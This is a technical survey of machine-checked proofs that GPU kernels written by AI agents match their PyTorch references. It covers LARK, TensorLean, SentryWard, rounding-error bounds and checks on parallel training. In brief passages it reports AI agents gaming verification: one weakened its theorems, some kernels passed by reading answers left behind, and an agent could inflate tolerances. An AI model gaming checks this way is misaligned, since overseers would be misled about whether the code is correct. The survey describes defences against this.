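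If a proof has ruled out mistakes in the formula for the whole grid, numerical tests can focus on inputs that cause rounding problems, such as very large values, long sums and numbers that nearly cancel. A failure then most likely means the kernel is too imprecise or the assembler has a bug.

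## How LARK lets AI agents prove kernels correct while a machine checks the proofs

Volta's users have to trust its checking program, and they need a second PTX kernel as the reference. Zhang and colleagues designed LARK to avoid both requirements. It compares a kernel directly with its PyTorch reference and produces a Lean proof that anyone can recheck without LARK. AI agents write most of the proof. LARK works on kernels in PTX, CUDA and HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA.

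### The statement to prove

For a kernel $K$ and a PyTorch reference $S$, LARK has to prove, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\forall x \in D,\ \forall \sigma:\quad \text{In}(\sigma, x) \implies K(\sigma)\!\downarrow \;\land\; \text{Out}(K(\sigma)) = S(x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the state of the GPU before the launch, meaning the contents of all its registers and memory.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
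| $\forall x \in D$ | For every input of the right shape and type |
| $\forall \sigma:\ \text{In}(\sigma, x)$ | For every starting state that holds $x$ at the agreed addresses |
| $K(\sigma)\!\downarrow$ | The kernel finishes without a fault, in the same final state whatever order the threads run in |
| $\text{Out}(K(\sigma)) = S(x)$ | The output's region of memory holds exactly what the reference computes |

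The statement must hold whatever the rest of memory contains, so a kernel can't pass by reading an answer that the reference left behind, as some KernelBench kernels did. Faults include dividing by zero, reading memory that holds no value, and making a misaligned access. But the statement constrains only the output region, and the model's memory is unbounded, so a kernel that also writes past the end of its output can still pass.

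### A model of the GPU and a strict translator

To give $K(\sigma)$ a precise meaning, the team built a mathematical model of a GPU in Lean before receiving any kernels. The model defines the GPU's state and how each instruction changes that state. The team also ran each instruction on a real GPU with random operands and compared the results with its definition. This exposed an error in one definition, which gave $e^x$ for an instruction that computes $2^x$.

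A program that uses no AI translates each kernel into this model. If it finds an instruction or pattern missing from the model, it stops and reports the problem. To catch misreadings, a separate formatter turns the translated kernel back into text, which must match the original byte for byte. A misreading gets through only if the formatter makes a matching mistake. For PTX, the formatter has 320 lines of code, compared with 1,405 for the part that reads the kernel, so people have much less code to trust.

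### Race freedom

Like Volta, the model runs the threads one after another from each barrier to the next. Zhang and colleagues call the stretch between two barriers a phase. This one order can stand for all the others if the threads don't interfere with each other within a phase, so LARK proves this first. Let $W(u)$ and $R(u)$ be the sets of locations that thread $u$ writes and reads during a phase. For any two different threads $u$ and $v$, LARK has to show that

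$$W(u) \cap W(v) = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad W(u) \cap R(v) = \varnothing.$$

The same has to hold between warps and between blocks.

The matrix multiplication with the missing barrier fails here. It multiplies a 64 × 256 matrix by a 256 × 512 matrix, and each block of 32 threads computes one tile of the output. The threads copy a piece of each input into shared memory, multiply the pieces on the tensor cores, add the result to running totals, and repeat this 16 times. They need a barrier after each multiplication so that no thread overwrites a piece that another is still reading. The problem is easier to see with two threads and two cells of shared memory, *a* and *b*, where each thread fills one cell and then reads both:

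| Phase | Thread 0 | Thread 1 | Race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy piece 1 | writes *a* | writes *b* | No |
| Multiply piece 1 | reads *a* and *b* | reads *a* and *b* | No |
| Multiply piece 1 and copy piece 2, with no barrier between | reads *a* and *b*, writes *a* | reads *a* and *b*, writes *b* | Yes |

In the last row, thread 1 may write *b* before thread 0 has read it. For the real kernel, LARK reports two threads and the cell where their accesses conflict, which shows where the barrier belongs.

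The translator usually writes the race-freedom proofs. For instance, if thread $t$ writes to address $4t$, no two threads write to the same address. An agent takes over when the address formula is too complicated for the translator, which happened for five of ten production kernels. LARK rejects any kernel that lacks a proof.

### Segments and their equivalence with PyTorch

The translated kernel, $F$, runs one instruction at a time, which makes it awkward to reason about, so an agent rewrites it as a shorter program, $G$, built from loops over larger segments. For the matrix multiplication, $G$ has a loop that runs 16 times. The second obligation is to prove that $F(\sigma) = G(\sigma)$ for every starting state $\sigma$ that holds a valid input.

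The third obligation is to prove that $G$ computes the PyTorch function, one segment at a time. After $j$ rounds of the loop, the running total for row $r$ and column $c$ of the output should be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{16j-1} A_{rk}\,B_{kc}.$$

This holds at the start, when $j = 0$ and the total is 0. Each round adds the next 16 products, so it also holds after every round. After 16 rounds, the total is the sum of all 256 products, which is the definition of the matrix product.

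Race freedom allows $F$ to stand in for the kernel under every thread order, so the three results combine to

$$\text{Out}(K(\sigma)) = \text{Out}(F(\sigma)) = \text{Out}(G(\sigma)) = S(x).$$

FlashAttention was the only complicated kernel the team tried to prove without segments, and its proof took 29% more input tokens that way. For two short kernels, proofs without segments took fewer tokens.

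An agent's mistake can waste time but can't make a wrong kernel pass. Fixed code generates the theorem from the task's list of inputs and outputs, so an agent can't weaken it. Rinard's agent sometimes did this with Axon. LARK accepts a proof only if Lean finds no gaps and no extra axioms. In two runs GPT-6 Luna, one of the models tested, wrote a faulty $G$, and the proof that $F$ equals $G$ failed. Other agents diagnose failed proofs and decide whether to keep trying. They called a correct kernel faulty three times, and each time a second agent overruled them, without which LARK would have lost some proofs.

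### Proofs, costs and failures

Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on KernelCraft, a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks. They generated one kernel for each task and language in advance, so every model had to verify the same code. On the twelve tasks with a single operator, they used four fairly small models:

| Model | Proved in PTX | Proved in CUDA | Proved in HIP | Input tokens per PTX proof (millions) |
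|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 315 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 | 715 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 148 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 | 446 |

The last column averages only the successful runs. DeepSeek and Luna succeeded only on the three easiest kernels, ReLU, SiLU and GELU, so their costs aren't comparable with GLM's.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 proved correct all five kernels that fuse several operations, including FlashAttention, while GLM 5.3 proved one of them. Opus used an average of 107 million input tokens and 1.7 million output tokens per kernel. Most of the input tokens come from resending the earlier conversation at every turn.

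GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per proved kernel in PTX and CUDA, including failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that verification keeps pace with generation, but at this price that is realistic only for kernels that a search has already selected.

None of the four models could prove the depthwise convolution in any language, or the batched matrix multiplication in PTX or CUDA. Both kernels run long chains of tensor-core steps in several warps per block. Every model got stuck when it had to combine these steps into one statement about a whole warp. On AMD's chip, the batched multiplication uses only one group of 64 threads per block, which avoids this problem, and GLM 5.3 proved it. The team didn't try Opus 5.5 on the single-operator tasks, so a stronger model might prove both.

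The team also made 42 faulty versions of verified kernels, each with one change, such as a wrong loop limit or a missing barrier. LARK rejected all of them:

| How LARK rejected the faulty kernel | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Fixed checks before any agent started | 11 |
| The race-freedom statement was false | 10 |
| The proof failed, and an agent showed that the kernel computes something else | 18 |
| The kernel needed an assumption that the task doesn't grant | 3 |

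Lean can't accept a proof of a false statement unless Lean itself has a bug, so a perfect score is not very surprising. The experiment is more useful for checking the theorem statement. Before these final runs, the team had corrected some of the theorem's assumptions and the rule for reading the output, both of which users have to trust.

### Production kernels

Zhang and colleagues then took ten kernels from open-source projects, mostly libraries for serving language models. LARK proved nine of them, but only after the team had rewritten them in a form that the translator accepts. Many of these edits left the computation unchanged, such as splitting a line with several operations into separate lines. But eight of the nine proved kernels also differ from the original in what they compute or which cases they handle. For example:

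| Kernel | Change |
|---|---|
| vLLM matrix multiplication with 4-bit weights | The weights are FP16, so the kernel no longer unpacks 4-bit numbers |
| vLLM rotary embedding | The kernel receives the right table rows instead of looking them up |
| SGLang RMSNorm | 64-bit indices became 32-bit |
| A minimal FlashAttention | Inputs and outputs are stored in FP16 instead of FP32 |

The theorem about the first kernel doesn't cover the unpacking of 4-bit weights, which is a natural place for a bug. Of the proved kernels, only SGLang's version of RMSNorm that also adds a second input had no such change.

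The tenth kernel computes softmax in llm.c, a small program for training language models. In its last step, threads with nothing left to do still read the final number of the row. The agent found a counterexample in which thread 0 reads position 50,256 of the output while thread 80 of the same block writes to it. The kernel discards the value that thread 0 read, so the output is correct and the race is harmless on the sizes tested. LARK rejected the kernel anyway, because its race rule applies even when the kernel doesn't use the value it reads. The team changed one line so that each thread reads only the position it will write, and Opus 5.5 then proved the kernel correct.

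### What LARK leaves to trust

| What users have to trust | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The definitions of GPU instructions | Comparison with real GPUs on random operands |
| That running race-free threads one at a time covers every order | Published theorems, which the team didn't prove in Lean |
| The Lean version of the PyTorch reference | Tests against PyTorch on random inputs |
| The formatter that prints the translated kernel | Its small size |
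| The memory layout and launch size | They come from the task, and LARK prints them with each result |
| Lean and its libraries | Wide use, although Lean's proof checker has had bugs |

Agents help write the Lean version of the reference, and no proof covers it. If it defined the wrong formula, LARK could prove a wrong kernel correct, whereas agents' other mistakes do no harm. People can review the Lean version once per task, before any kernel exists, and it is much shorter than a kernel.

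LARK treats all floating-point arithmetic as exact, so, like Volta, it can't detect rounding or overflow errors. It also treats approximate instructions as exact, and rounded constants, such as the one for $\log_2 e$, as the numbers they approximate. Users still have to test for rounding and overflow on a GPU, which involves the difficult task of choosing a tolerance and suitable inputs. TensorLean, another Lean framework for PTX, can include rounding error in its theorems.

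The translator rejects BF16, 8-bit formats, atomic operations and the asynchronous instructions that the fastest kernels on recent NVIDIA GPUs use. Each theorem also covers only one set of tensor sizes.

### Safety proofs without full equivalence

For most kernels, *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) addresses an easier problem. An AI agent proves that a CUDA kernel has no data races and never accesses memory outside its arrays, but not that its output is right. The agent adds annotations to the code, and VerCors, an existing verification tool, checks them with an SMT solver.

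In VerCors, a thread needs the whole permission for a memory location to write to it, and any fraction of that permission to read it. Permissions for one location never add up to more than 1, so if one thread can write there, no other thread can read or write. The agent has to describe how the threads share these permissions and how they exchange them at barriers.

The agent established memory and thread safety for 74 of the 100 single-operation kernels in KernelBench, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. It failed on 17 because the solver was unstable, so a small change such as removing a term from a sum could decide whether a proof succeeded. The other nine were too difficult for the agent or used features that VerCors doesn't support. VerCors can't handle tensor cores.

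ProofWright also proved full equivalence for 14 of the 74 kernels. In all 14, each thread computes one output from the matching input. ProofWright first proves in Rocq that two mathematical formulas agree. A language model then turns the result into annotations for VerCors, and a person has to check that the annotations match the proof. In the published ReLU example, the Rocq proof shows that ReLU equals $(x + |x|)/2$, but the annotation and the kernel both compute $x + |x|/2$, which gives 3 instead of 2 when $x$ is 2. VerCors would accept this kernel because it matches its annotation. The mistake may be only a misprint. LARK avoids this kind of mismatch by proving the kernel and the reference equal within Lean.

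### Asynchronous kernels

Recent NVIDIA GPUs can copy data and multiply matrices in the background while threads do other work. Warp-specialized kernels use this by having one warp fetch the next piece of data while another starts multiplying the current one. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic checker for such kernels.

These kernels use a barrier that opens when all expected threads have arrived and all registered copies have finished. Suppose a thread registers and starts copy A, then does the same for copy B. If it registers B before A finishes, the barrier waits for both. If A finishes first, nothing is outstanding, so the barrier opens early and the multiplication may use B's memory before the data is there. Because this depends on timing, a test may never trigger the error.

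SentryWard simulates one run and records which events each barrier waits for. It then proves that these events stay the same in every possible order of events, or finds an order in which they change. If the proof succeeds, it checks for races and for memory that the kernel releases too early. Finally, it compares the output with a PyTorch reference over the real numbers.

The team tested 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, each with fixed sizes:

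| Result | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Verified | 105 |
| Flagged for a possible error in synchronization or memory use | 64 |
| Unsupported, because control flow depends on data | 17 |
| Not equal to the reference | 2 |
| Ran out of time | 1 |

SentryWard's successful checks took a median of 14.9 seconds and needed no AI agent, so they use far fewer resources than LARK's. But users must trust SentryWard's code, because no proof assistant checks its results.

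One of the bugs was in a kernel from FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels. The kernel reused a buffer before another warp had finished reading it, but still passed all 1,534 tests. When the team inserted a delay before the last read, 637 of the tests failed. After they added a barrier, all the tests passed, even with the delay. A flagged kernel can still give correct results in practice. In one from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library, the source code lacks a necessary wait, but the compiler the team used inserts it.

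SentryWard can also find barriers that a kernel doesn't need. The team deleted 37.7% of the executed synchronization steps across 95 kernels and rechecked each change. Among the 83 kernels that changed, the median speedup was 1.0% and the largest was 15%.

### The PTX memory model

SentryWard assumes that all threads see a write as soon as it happens, which real GPUs don't guarantee. Unless both threads use the right synchronization instructions, one may write a result and then set a flag to signal that it's ready, while the other sees the flag but still reads the old result. NVIDIA's memory model for PTX specifies which values a read may return. *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (Lustig, Sahasrabuddhe and Giroux, 2019) turns NVIDIA's English description into formal rules and gives a machine-checked proof that these rules correctly support the synchronization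 operations of a C++-like language. Unlike some other GPU memory models, PTX doesn't require programs to be free of races, which makes its rules more complicated.

Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), at the company SF Tensor, built on these rules in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*. Their Lean model first lets every read return any value, then discards the executions that break the rules. A proof must show that every remaining execution that finishes gives the right output. The model covers asynchronous copies and matrix multiplications, atomic operations, and branches that depend on data.

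In the LARK paper's simplest example, two threads each add 1 to a shared counter with an atomic instruction, which returns the counter's previous value. The thread that gets 0 sets x to 1, and the thread that gets 1 sets y to 2. Either thread may go first, but atomicity prevents both from getting 0, so the final values are always the same. Volta and SentryWard can't check this kernel because each thread's branch depends on a value it reads from memory.

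The team, with help from several AI models, also proved the correctness of a FlashAttention kernel, several matrix multiplications and a sequence of three kernels that sends each token to one of two experts. Unlike LARK's theorems, most of these cover many tensor sizes at once. But the proofs take 34,034 lines for 454 PTX instructions, and half of those lines are for one matrix multiplication with asynchronous copies, which has only 98 instructions. The team wrote all the kernels by hand to keep them simple, and compiled code would probably be harder to prove correct.

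These theorems also treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, and they hold only if the kernel never triggers undefined behavior, such as a misaligned access. Unlike LARK, they do not prove that a kernel finishes. Koska and colleagues consider this acceptable because a timeout can catch a kernel that hangs, while a wrong result can go unnoticed through a whole training run.

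## How TensorLean and related work bound rounding error inside the proof

Most of the kernel proofs described so far, including LARK's and Volta's, treat arithmetic as exact. Numerical analysts have a standard way to put rounding back in. They write the computed result of an operation as the exact result times a factor close to 1:

$$\text{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u.$$

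Here $\circ$ is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The limit $u$, called the unit roundoff, is half the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. It is 2⁻²⁴ in FP32, 2⁻¹¹ in FP16 and 2⁻⁸ in BF16. The formula holds unless the result overflows or is one of the smallest numbers in the format.

### A bound for dot products

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a dot product, $s = x_1y_1 + \dots + x_ny_n$. With three products added from left to right, the computer gets

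$$\hat s = \Big(\big(x_1y_1(1+\delta_1) + x_2y_2(1+\delta_2)\big)(1+\delta_3) + x_3y_3(1+\delta_4)\Big)(1+\delta_5).$$

If we multiply this out, $x_1y_1$ has three factors: $(1+\delta_1)(1+\delta_3)(1+\delta_5)$. With $n$ products, no term has more than $n$ factors, one from its multiplication and at most $n-1$ from additions. Together these factors differ from 1 by at most $(1+u)^n - 1$. Since $(1+u)^n \le e^{nu} \le 1/(1-nu)$ when $nu < 1$,

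$$|\hat s - s| \le \frac{nu}{1-nu} \sum_{i=1}^n |x_iy_i|.$$

This bound holds for every order of addition, so a proof can allow a kernel to regroup its sums and still limit the error. LLVM's `reassoc` flag and Icing allow regrouping without limiting the error.

The bound is proportional to the sum of the products' absolute values, which can be much larger than the result. If 4,096 products alternate between 1 and −1, the exact result is 0, but their absolute values add up to 4,096, so the FP32 bound allows an error of about 1.

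For $n$ = 4,096, the errors are as follows, as percentages of the sum of absolute products:

| Format of all the arithmetic | nu | Largest possible error, added one by one | Largest possible error, added in pairs | Typical error, added one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00024 | 0.024% | 0.00008% | 0.0004% |
| FP16 | 2 | no bound | 0.64% | 3% |
| BF16 | 16 | no bound | 5.3% | 25% |

The formula gives no bound for FP16 and BF16 because it requires $nu < 1$. The expression $(1+u)^n - 1$ is still a valid limit, but in BF16 it allows an error of up to 8.6 million times the sum of absolute products. Low-precision sums can also have large errors in practice. For example, a running BF16 sum of ones stops increasing at 256.

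Adding in pairs combines 4,096 products in only 12 rounds, so each product has at most 13 rounding-error factors instead of 4,096.

### Why typical errors are smaller

The worst case requires nearly every rounding error to be as large as possible and to push the result in the same direction. Usually the errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so the total grows roughly with $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. For 4,096 products, $\sqrt n$ is 64, which gives the last column of the table.

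Shi builds on a theorem by Higham and Mary (2019) that makes this precise. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, the error is at most about $\lambda\sqrt n\,u$ times the sum of absolute products, with probability at least about

$$1 - 2n\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

For 4,096 products in FP32 and $\lambda = 6$, the limit is 0.0023%, about a tenth of the worst-case bound. The chance that the error exceeds this limit is at most about 1 in 8,000.

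This probability describes a model of rounding, not repeated GPU runs, in which the same additions in the same order always have the same errors. Shi notes that the assumption fails for inputs such as tensors of identical values, whose errors repeat. The tensor cores that Badash and colleagues studied are another problem because they cut off extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest number. When the running total is positive, these errors all push the result down, so they don't cancel.

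The worst-case bound can be very pessimistic. For Martínez and Sorensen's matrix-vector kernel, which adds about a million products one by one, the error bound is about 17,500 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest difference from PyTorch was 53.5. Adding the products pairwise instead would reduce the bound to about 0.33.

Researchers automated this kind of analysis well before AI systems wrote kernels. Gappa, FPTaylor and Daisy take a formula and a range for each input, and calculate a bound on the rounding error. Gappa and FPTaylor can also produce proofs for a proof assistant to check. These tools were designed for short numerical programs. Using the same approach on a GPU kernel first requires showing which formula its thousands of threads compute.

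### TensorLean

TensorLean, a Lean framework from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, does both. According to Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, it works on PTX compiled from unmodified source code, and proves that a kernel

- has no data races,
- finishes,
- gives the correct output within a stated tolerance, and
- leaves the rest of memory unchanged.

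LARK doesn't prove the last property.

A developer writes the specification in Lean, using PyTorch's names for operations. Its five parts are `spec_math`, `spec_mut`, `spec_layout`, `spec_tol` and `requires`. The formula, memory layout and tolerance are in separate parts, so a reviewer can read the formula without working through addresses.

The proof splits the error in two. Let $K(x)$ be the kernel's actual output, $K_{\mathbb R}(x)$ the output it would have with exact arithmetic, and $S(x)$ the specified result. Then

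$$|K(x) - S(x)| \le |K(x) - K_{\mathbb R}(x)| + |K_{\mathbb R}(x) - S(x)|.$$

The first term on the right is rounding error, and the second is error from any mistake in the formula. TensorLean proves that the second term is zero, bounds the first separately, and then combines the two results.

An ordinary test uses one tolerance for both rounding error and any difference between the kernel's formula and the specification's, so a mistake in the formula, such as the wrong sign in the FlagGems normalization kernel, can pass as rounding. A proof that the two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic would fail for this kernel, however loose the tolerance was. It would also fail for a kernel that deliberately uses an approximation of GELU that needs less computation, unless the specification uses the same approximation.

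To find the formula, TensorLean builds a graph of which operations must happen before which others. It uses the graph to prove that there are no races, for all thread blocks, threads and loop iterations at once. Without races, every order leads to the same final memory, so TensorLean can run the kernel on symbols in a single order, as Volta does.

Volta runs every iteration of a loop, while TensorLean looks for a formula that describes the state after any number of iterations. It does this for semirings, which are systems with an "addition" and a "multiplication" that follow the usual rules for grouping and distributing. Ordinary sums and products form a semiring, and so do maximums and sums, because

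$$a + \max(b, c) = \max(a+b,\, a+c).$$

The same method can therefore handle the running sum and the running maximum in FlashAttention's softmax. Each loop needs one query to an SMT solver. Developers can also put assertions in the source code as hints. TensorLean proves each assertion once and then reuses it.

The team checked 149 kernel instances, including every kernel in FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4:

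| Kernels | Instances | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 102 | 56 | 46 |
| Others | 47 | 27 | 20 |
| Total | 149 | 83 | 66 |

The 66 failures revealed 38 bugs in six projects, and the team reported all of the bugs to the developers. Of these, 23 were in FlashAttention, 7 in Liger Kernel, 3 in TileOPs, 2 each in TileLang and DeepGEMM, and 1 in Triton. Sutter writes that each of the 46 FlashAttention failures came from a bug in the source code, which would mean that TensorLean rejected no correct FlashAttention kernel.

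Half of the 38 bugs involve memory access errors, 13 are numerical bugs, and 7 are data races. Some bugs belong to more than one category. Proofs over the real numbers are most likely to miss the numerical bugs.

A data race in FlashAttention-4 never appeared in 17,760 test runs. If those runs were independent, they rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 5,900. At that rate, a training job that ran the kernel six million times would get about 1,000 wrong results. The true rate could also be zero on current hardware, since a race doesn't always affect the output.

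SentryWard gives independent evidence that FlashAttention has synchronization problems. Wu and colleagues used it to check 21 configurations and flagged 16. In ten versions of the forward pass, the kernel may release a buffer in the GPU's tensor memory, which holds results from the tensor cores, while another operation is still reading it. FlashAttention's developers confirmed this.

TensorLean's specifications total 10,278 lines, compared with 151,285 lines of kernel source, so a reviewer who trusts the framework has about a fifteenth as much to read. Users have to trust the framework's 1,800-line program for reading PTX, its definitions of PTX instructions, and any answers from the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5 that Lean doesn't recheck.

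### One definition for exact and rounded arithmetic

A proof can work directly with floating-point values instead of bounding their difference from exact arithmetic. This requires formally defining the reference program with the same kind of numbers. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean framework where the user defines a neural network once and then chooses the kind of number it uses.

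The definition of a tiny network that computes $2x - 1$ can be used in three ways. Over the real numbers, one can prove theorems about the formula. In FP32, the same definition gives rounded results. With intervals, it gives a range that contains every possible result. For example, if $x$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, the output is between 0.8 and 1.2. These ranges can be too wide. For $x - x$, simple interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2 instead of exactly 0, because it treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated. TorchLean also supports affine bounds, which write a result in terms of the inputs and can avoid some of this extra width.

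George and colleagues want exact and rounded arithmetic in one framework because a proof about one may not hold for the other. They cite 2020 work by Jia and Rinard, who used rounding errors to refute claims that small changes to a network's input can't change its answer. TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* describes FloatLib, a library for choosing a numerical precision and proving bounds on rounding error.

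TorchLean also proves that a formula in the style of FlashAttention equals ordinary attention. The theorem doesn't cover the CUDA code that computes the formula. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* states that Lean "does not look inside a compiled .cu kernel". A network can use fast CUDA kernels in TorchLean, but users have to trust them or check them some other way.

### Proving identical FP32 results

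In October 2026, Browne and colleagues used TorchLean's definitions to check CUDA kernels written by an AI agent. Two ordinary programs translate each kernel and its PyTorch reference into Lean. An SMT solver or a second agent then tries to prove that their FP32 results are identical for every input. Separately, VerCors checks the CUDA code for data races and invalid memory accesses, using annotations from the first agent.

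Addition and multiplication follow the exact FP32 rules. Exponentials are harder because the floating-point standard doesn't require them to be correctly rounded, so different libraries can return different bits. The proof therefore treats the exponential as an unknown function that both programs call. For the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the kernel and the reference apply this function to the same number and then do the same arithmetic, so their results match no matter what the function returns.

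The method can't use the rule $e^{x+y} = e^x e^y$, which fails in floating point. Volta's proof for FlashAttention depends on that rule, so this method would reject the same kernel. It also rejects regrouped sums because the specification fixes the order of additions. This is a serious restriction for fast kernels, although Browne and colleagues weren't trying to write them. The order of additions in PyTorch's matrix library depends on the batch size and the GPU, so a kernel that matches the Lean specification exactly can still differ from PyTorch's output.

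The team selected 30 KernelBench problems that their translators support. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 up to five valid attempts at each:

| Type of problem | Problems | Equality proved, Terra | Equality proved, Opus | Equality and safety proved, Terra | Equality and safety proved, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output per input, such as ReLU | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
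| Matrix multiplication with further steps | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 30 | 11 | 22 |

The experiment took about 23 hours, and the checks needed no GPU. Safety was the main obstacle for Opus. One kernel was already safe, but VerCors couldn't confirm this until the agent stated the array lengths and repeated them for each loop.

Some of the rejected kernels were correct over the real numbers but not in FP32:

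| Operation | What the kernel did | How FP32 results differ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU after a matrix multiplication | Replaced only numbers below 0 | For −0.0, it returns −0.0 instead of 0.0 |
| Softmax | Found the maximum with CUDA's `fmaxf` | It ignores a NaN that the reference would pass on |
| ELU, an activation function | Called the faster `__expf` instead of `expf` | The approximate exponential can return different bits |

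The real numbers and the integers have no negative zero or NaN, and the reals have only one exponential function, so a proof that uses those numbers can't detect differences in any of these. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to include the inputs that reveal differences in how kernels handle negative zero and NaN. Opus eventually corrected the ReLU kernel, while Terra used `fmaxf` in all five of its softmax attempts.

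The method can also reject a correct kernel. One of Opus's ReLU versions replaced every number less than or equal to 0 with 0, which gives the right result for every input. The solver couldn't prove this equivalent to the maximum in the specification, so the attempt failed.

The proofs depend on several assumptions. The program that translates CUDA into Lean assumes that the kernel has no races and runs its threads in sequence. VerCors checks for races, but no proof covers the translation. Users also have to trust the SMT solver's answers and assume that the kernel and PyTorch use the same exponential function. That last assumption holds if both call the same library routine on the same device, but it can fail if, for example, PyTorch runs on a CPU.

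### Choosing a tolerance that can be proved

In TensorLean, the developer who writes the specification chooses the tolerance. If an AI agent writes the specification instead, it could make a difficult proof easier by raising the tolerance, much as Rinard's agent weakened some of its theorems. Lean would accept the proof even with the absolute tolerance of 10,000 that one Liger-Kernel test uses, although the theorem would then be almost useless as a limit on rounding error.

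*RESOLVE* similarly points out that a test's tolerance determines which bugs it can detect. The paper's proofs ignore numerical error and show only that two kernels perform the same algebraic computation. It suggests concrete error budgets as future work.

A proof also has to cover every allowed input. If every number in both matrices becomes 1,000 times larger, the rounding error in their product can become a million times larger. No fixed absolute tolerance can hold for inputs of every magnitude, so the specification has to limit the inputs' magnitude or let the tolerance grow with it.

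A kernel might multiply BF16 numbers, add 4,096 products in FP32, and round the result to BF16. If all the products are positive, adding them contributes an error of at most 0.024% and the final rounding at most 0.39%. Even this worst-case total is well below KernelBench's relative tolerance of 1%.

Rounding error is harder to bound usefully when the products have mixed signs. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the absolute products add up to about 2,600, while a typical result is around 64. For an output close to zero, KernelBench allows an error of about 0.01. The typical error from adding one by one is also about 0.01, but the bound is 0.64, which is too large to prove that the kernel meets the tolerance. Adding in pairs lowers the bound to 0.002, which is small enough. A developer may therefore have to choose a different order of additions to make a useful proof possible.

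One can also derive the tolerance from the number formats. Shi describes a proposal for AMD's aiter library, where some tests have a fixed absolute tolerance of 100. The proposal would set the relative tolerance to a safety factor times the largest of three numbers: the unit roundoff of the calculation, the unit roundoff of the output, and $K u_{\text{acc}}$, where $K$ is the length of the sum and $u_{\text{acc}}$ is the unit roundoff of the running total. For a kernel that sums 4,096 products in FP32, with BF16 inputs and outputs, the largest number is 0.0039. If the kernel keeps the running total in BF16 instead, the largest number is 16. With any safety factor of 1 or more, the tolerance is then at least 1,600%, so the formula would accept almost any output from the kernels that most need checking.

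To avoid this, the specification has to fix the format of the running total before the agent writes the kernel. Shi's numoracle requires this, and it has a worst-case mode that doesn't assume rounding errors average out to zero. Numoracle checks one input at a time, so it proves nothing about other inputs, but its limits can be much tighter than a bound that covers every input. Shah and Shrestha check directly whether a kernel keeps an FP32 total, and a developer could require that in the specification alongside the tolerance.

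## Certifying rewritten training code, from parallel plans to whole runs

Proofs about individual kernels don't cover the code that connects them, and a training program has a lot of that code. In each step, the program reads a batch of text, predicts the next tokens (the forward pass) and computes the loss, which measures how poor the predictions were. The backward pass then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The GPUs combine their gradients, and the optimizer adjusts the weights, usually using running averages it keeps for each weight. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so an error in one step affects all the later ones.

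Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to check training programs before long runs. On five recent models and three open-source frameworks it found 61 problems, 32 of which were silent, meaning that training continued with a falling loss. These examples come from different parts of the program:

| Part of training | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The loss skipped the token that ends a reply | The model didn't learn to stop |
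| Communication | Eight GPUs added up a gradient that they had already added up | Some gradients were eight times too large |
| Optimizer | It stored the weights in BF16 | 92% of sampled weights that should have changed didn't |
| Restart | The optimizer lost its step count | The loss differed by up to 3.7% from an uninterrupted run |
| Loading weights | 32 square matrices were transposed | The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 |

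The optimizer fault has the same cause as a BF16 sum of ones getting stuck at 256. BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, but a typical update at a learning rate of 0.000005 is only about 0.000005, so rounding discards it.

Random numbers also complicate equivalence checking. Some models use dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. If a rewrite draws the same random numbers in a different order, it zeroes different values and so produces different trained weights, even in exact arithmetic.

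### Proving a parallel plan equal to the single-device model

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so engineers split the work among thousands. Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different part of the batch, tensor parallelism splits individual matrices, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. Training frameworks combine all three and insert communication wherever one GPU needs another's results. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) counted 79 parallelization bugs in the records of three frameworks. These bugs are hard to find by testing because nobody can run the full model on one device for comparison, and the usual rounding differences can hide a real error.

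TrainVerify instead compares two graphs of operations, one for a single imaginary device and one for the parallel plan. Both cover a complete training step, including the backward pass. For each tensor $t$ in the single-device graph, the framework records how the GPUs hold its pieces $t_i$. TrainVerify then has to prove that

$$\forall x:\quad t(x) = \bigoplus_i t_i(x),$$

where $\bigoplus$ means taking any one copy, joining slices, or adding partial values, depending on how the plan splits $t$.

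Suppose one number in a gradient is 1 · 3 + 2 · 4 = 11, and two GPUs each compute one of the products, getting 3 and 8. An all-reduce adds the values from all GPUs and gives each GPU the total, so both end up with 11. If the plan lacks the all-reduce, the GPUs continue with 3 and 8, and neither has the correct gradient. The training library Megatron-LM once had a communication bug in the backward pass of a layer split across GPUs in a similar way.

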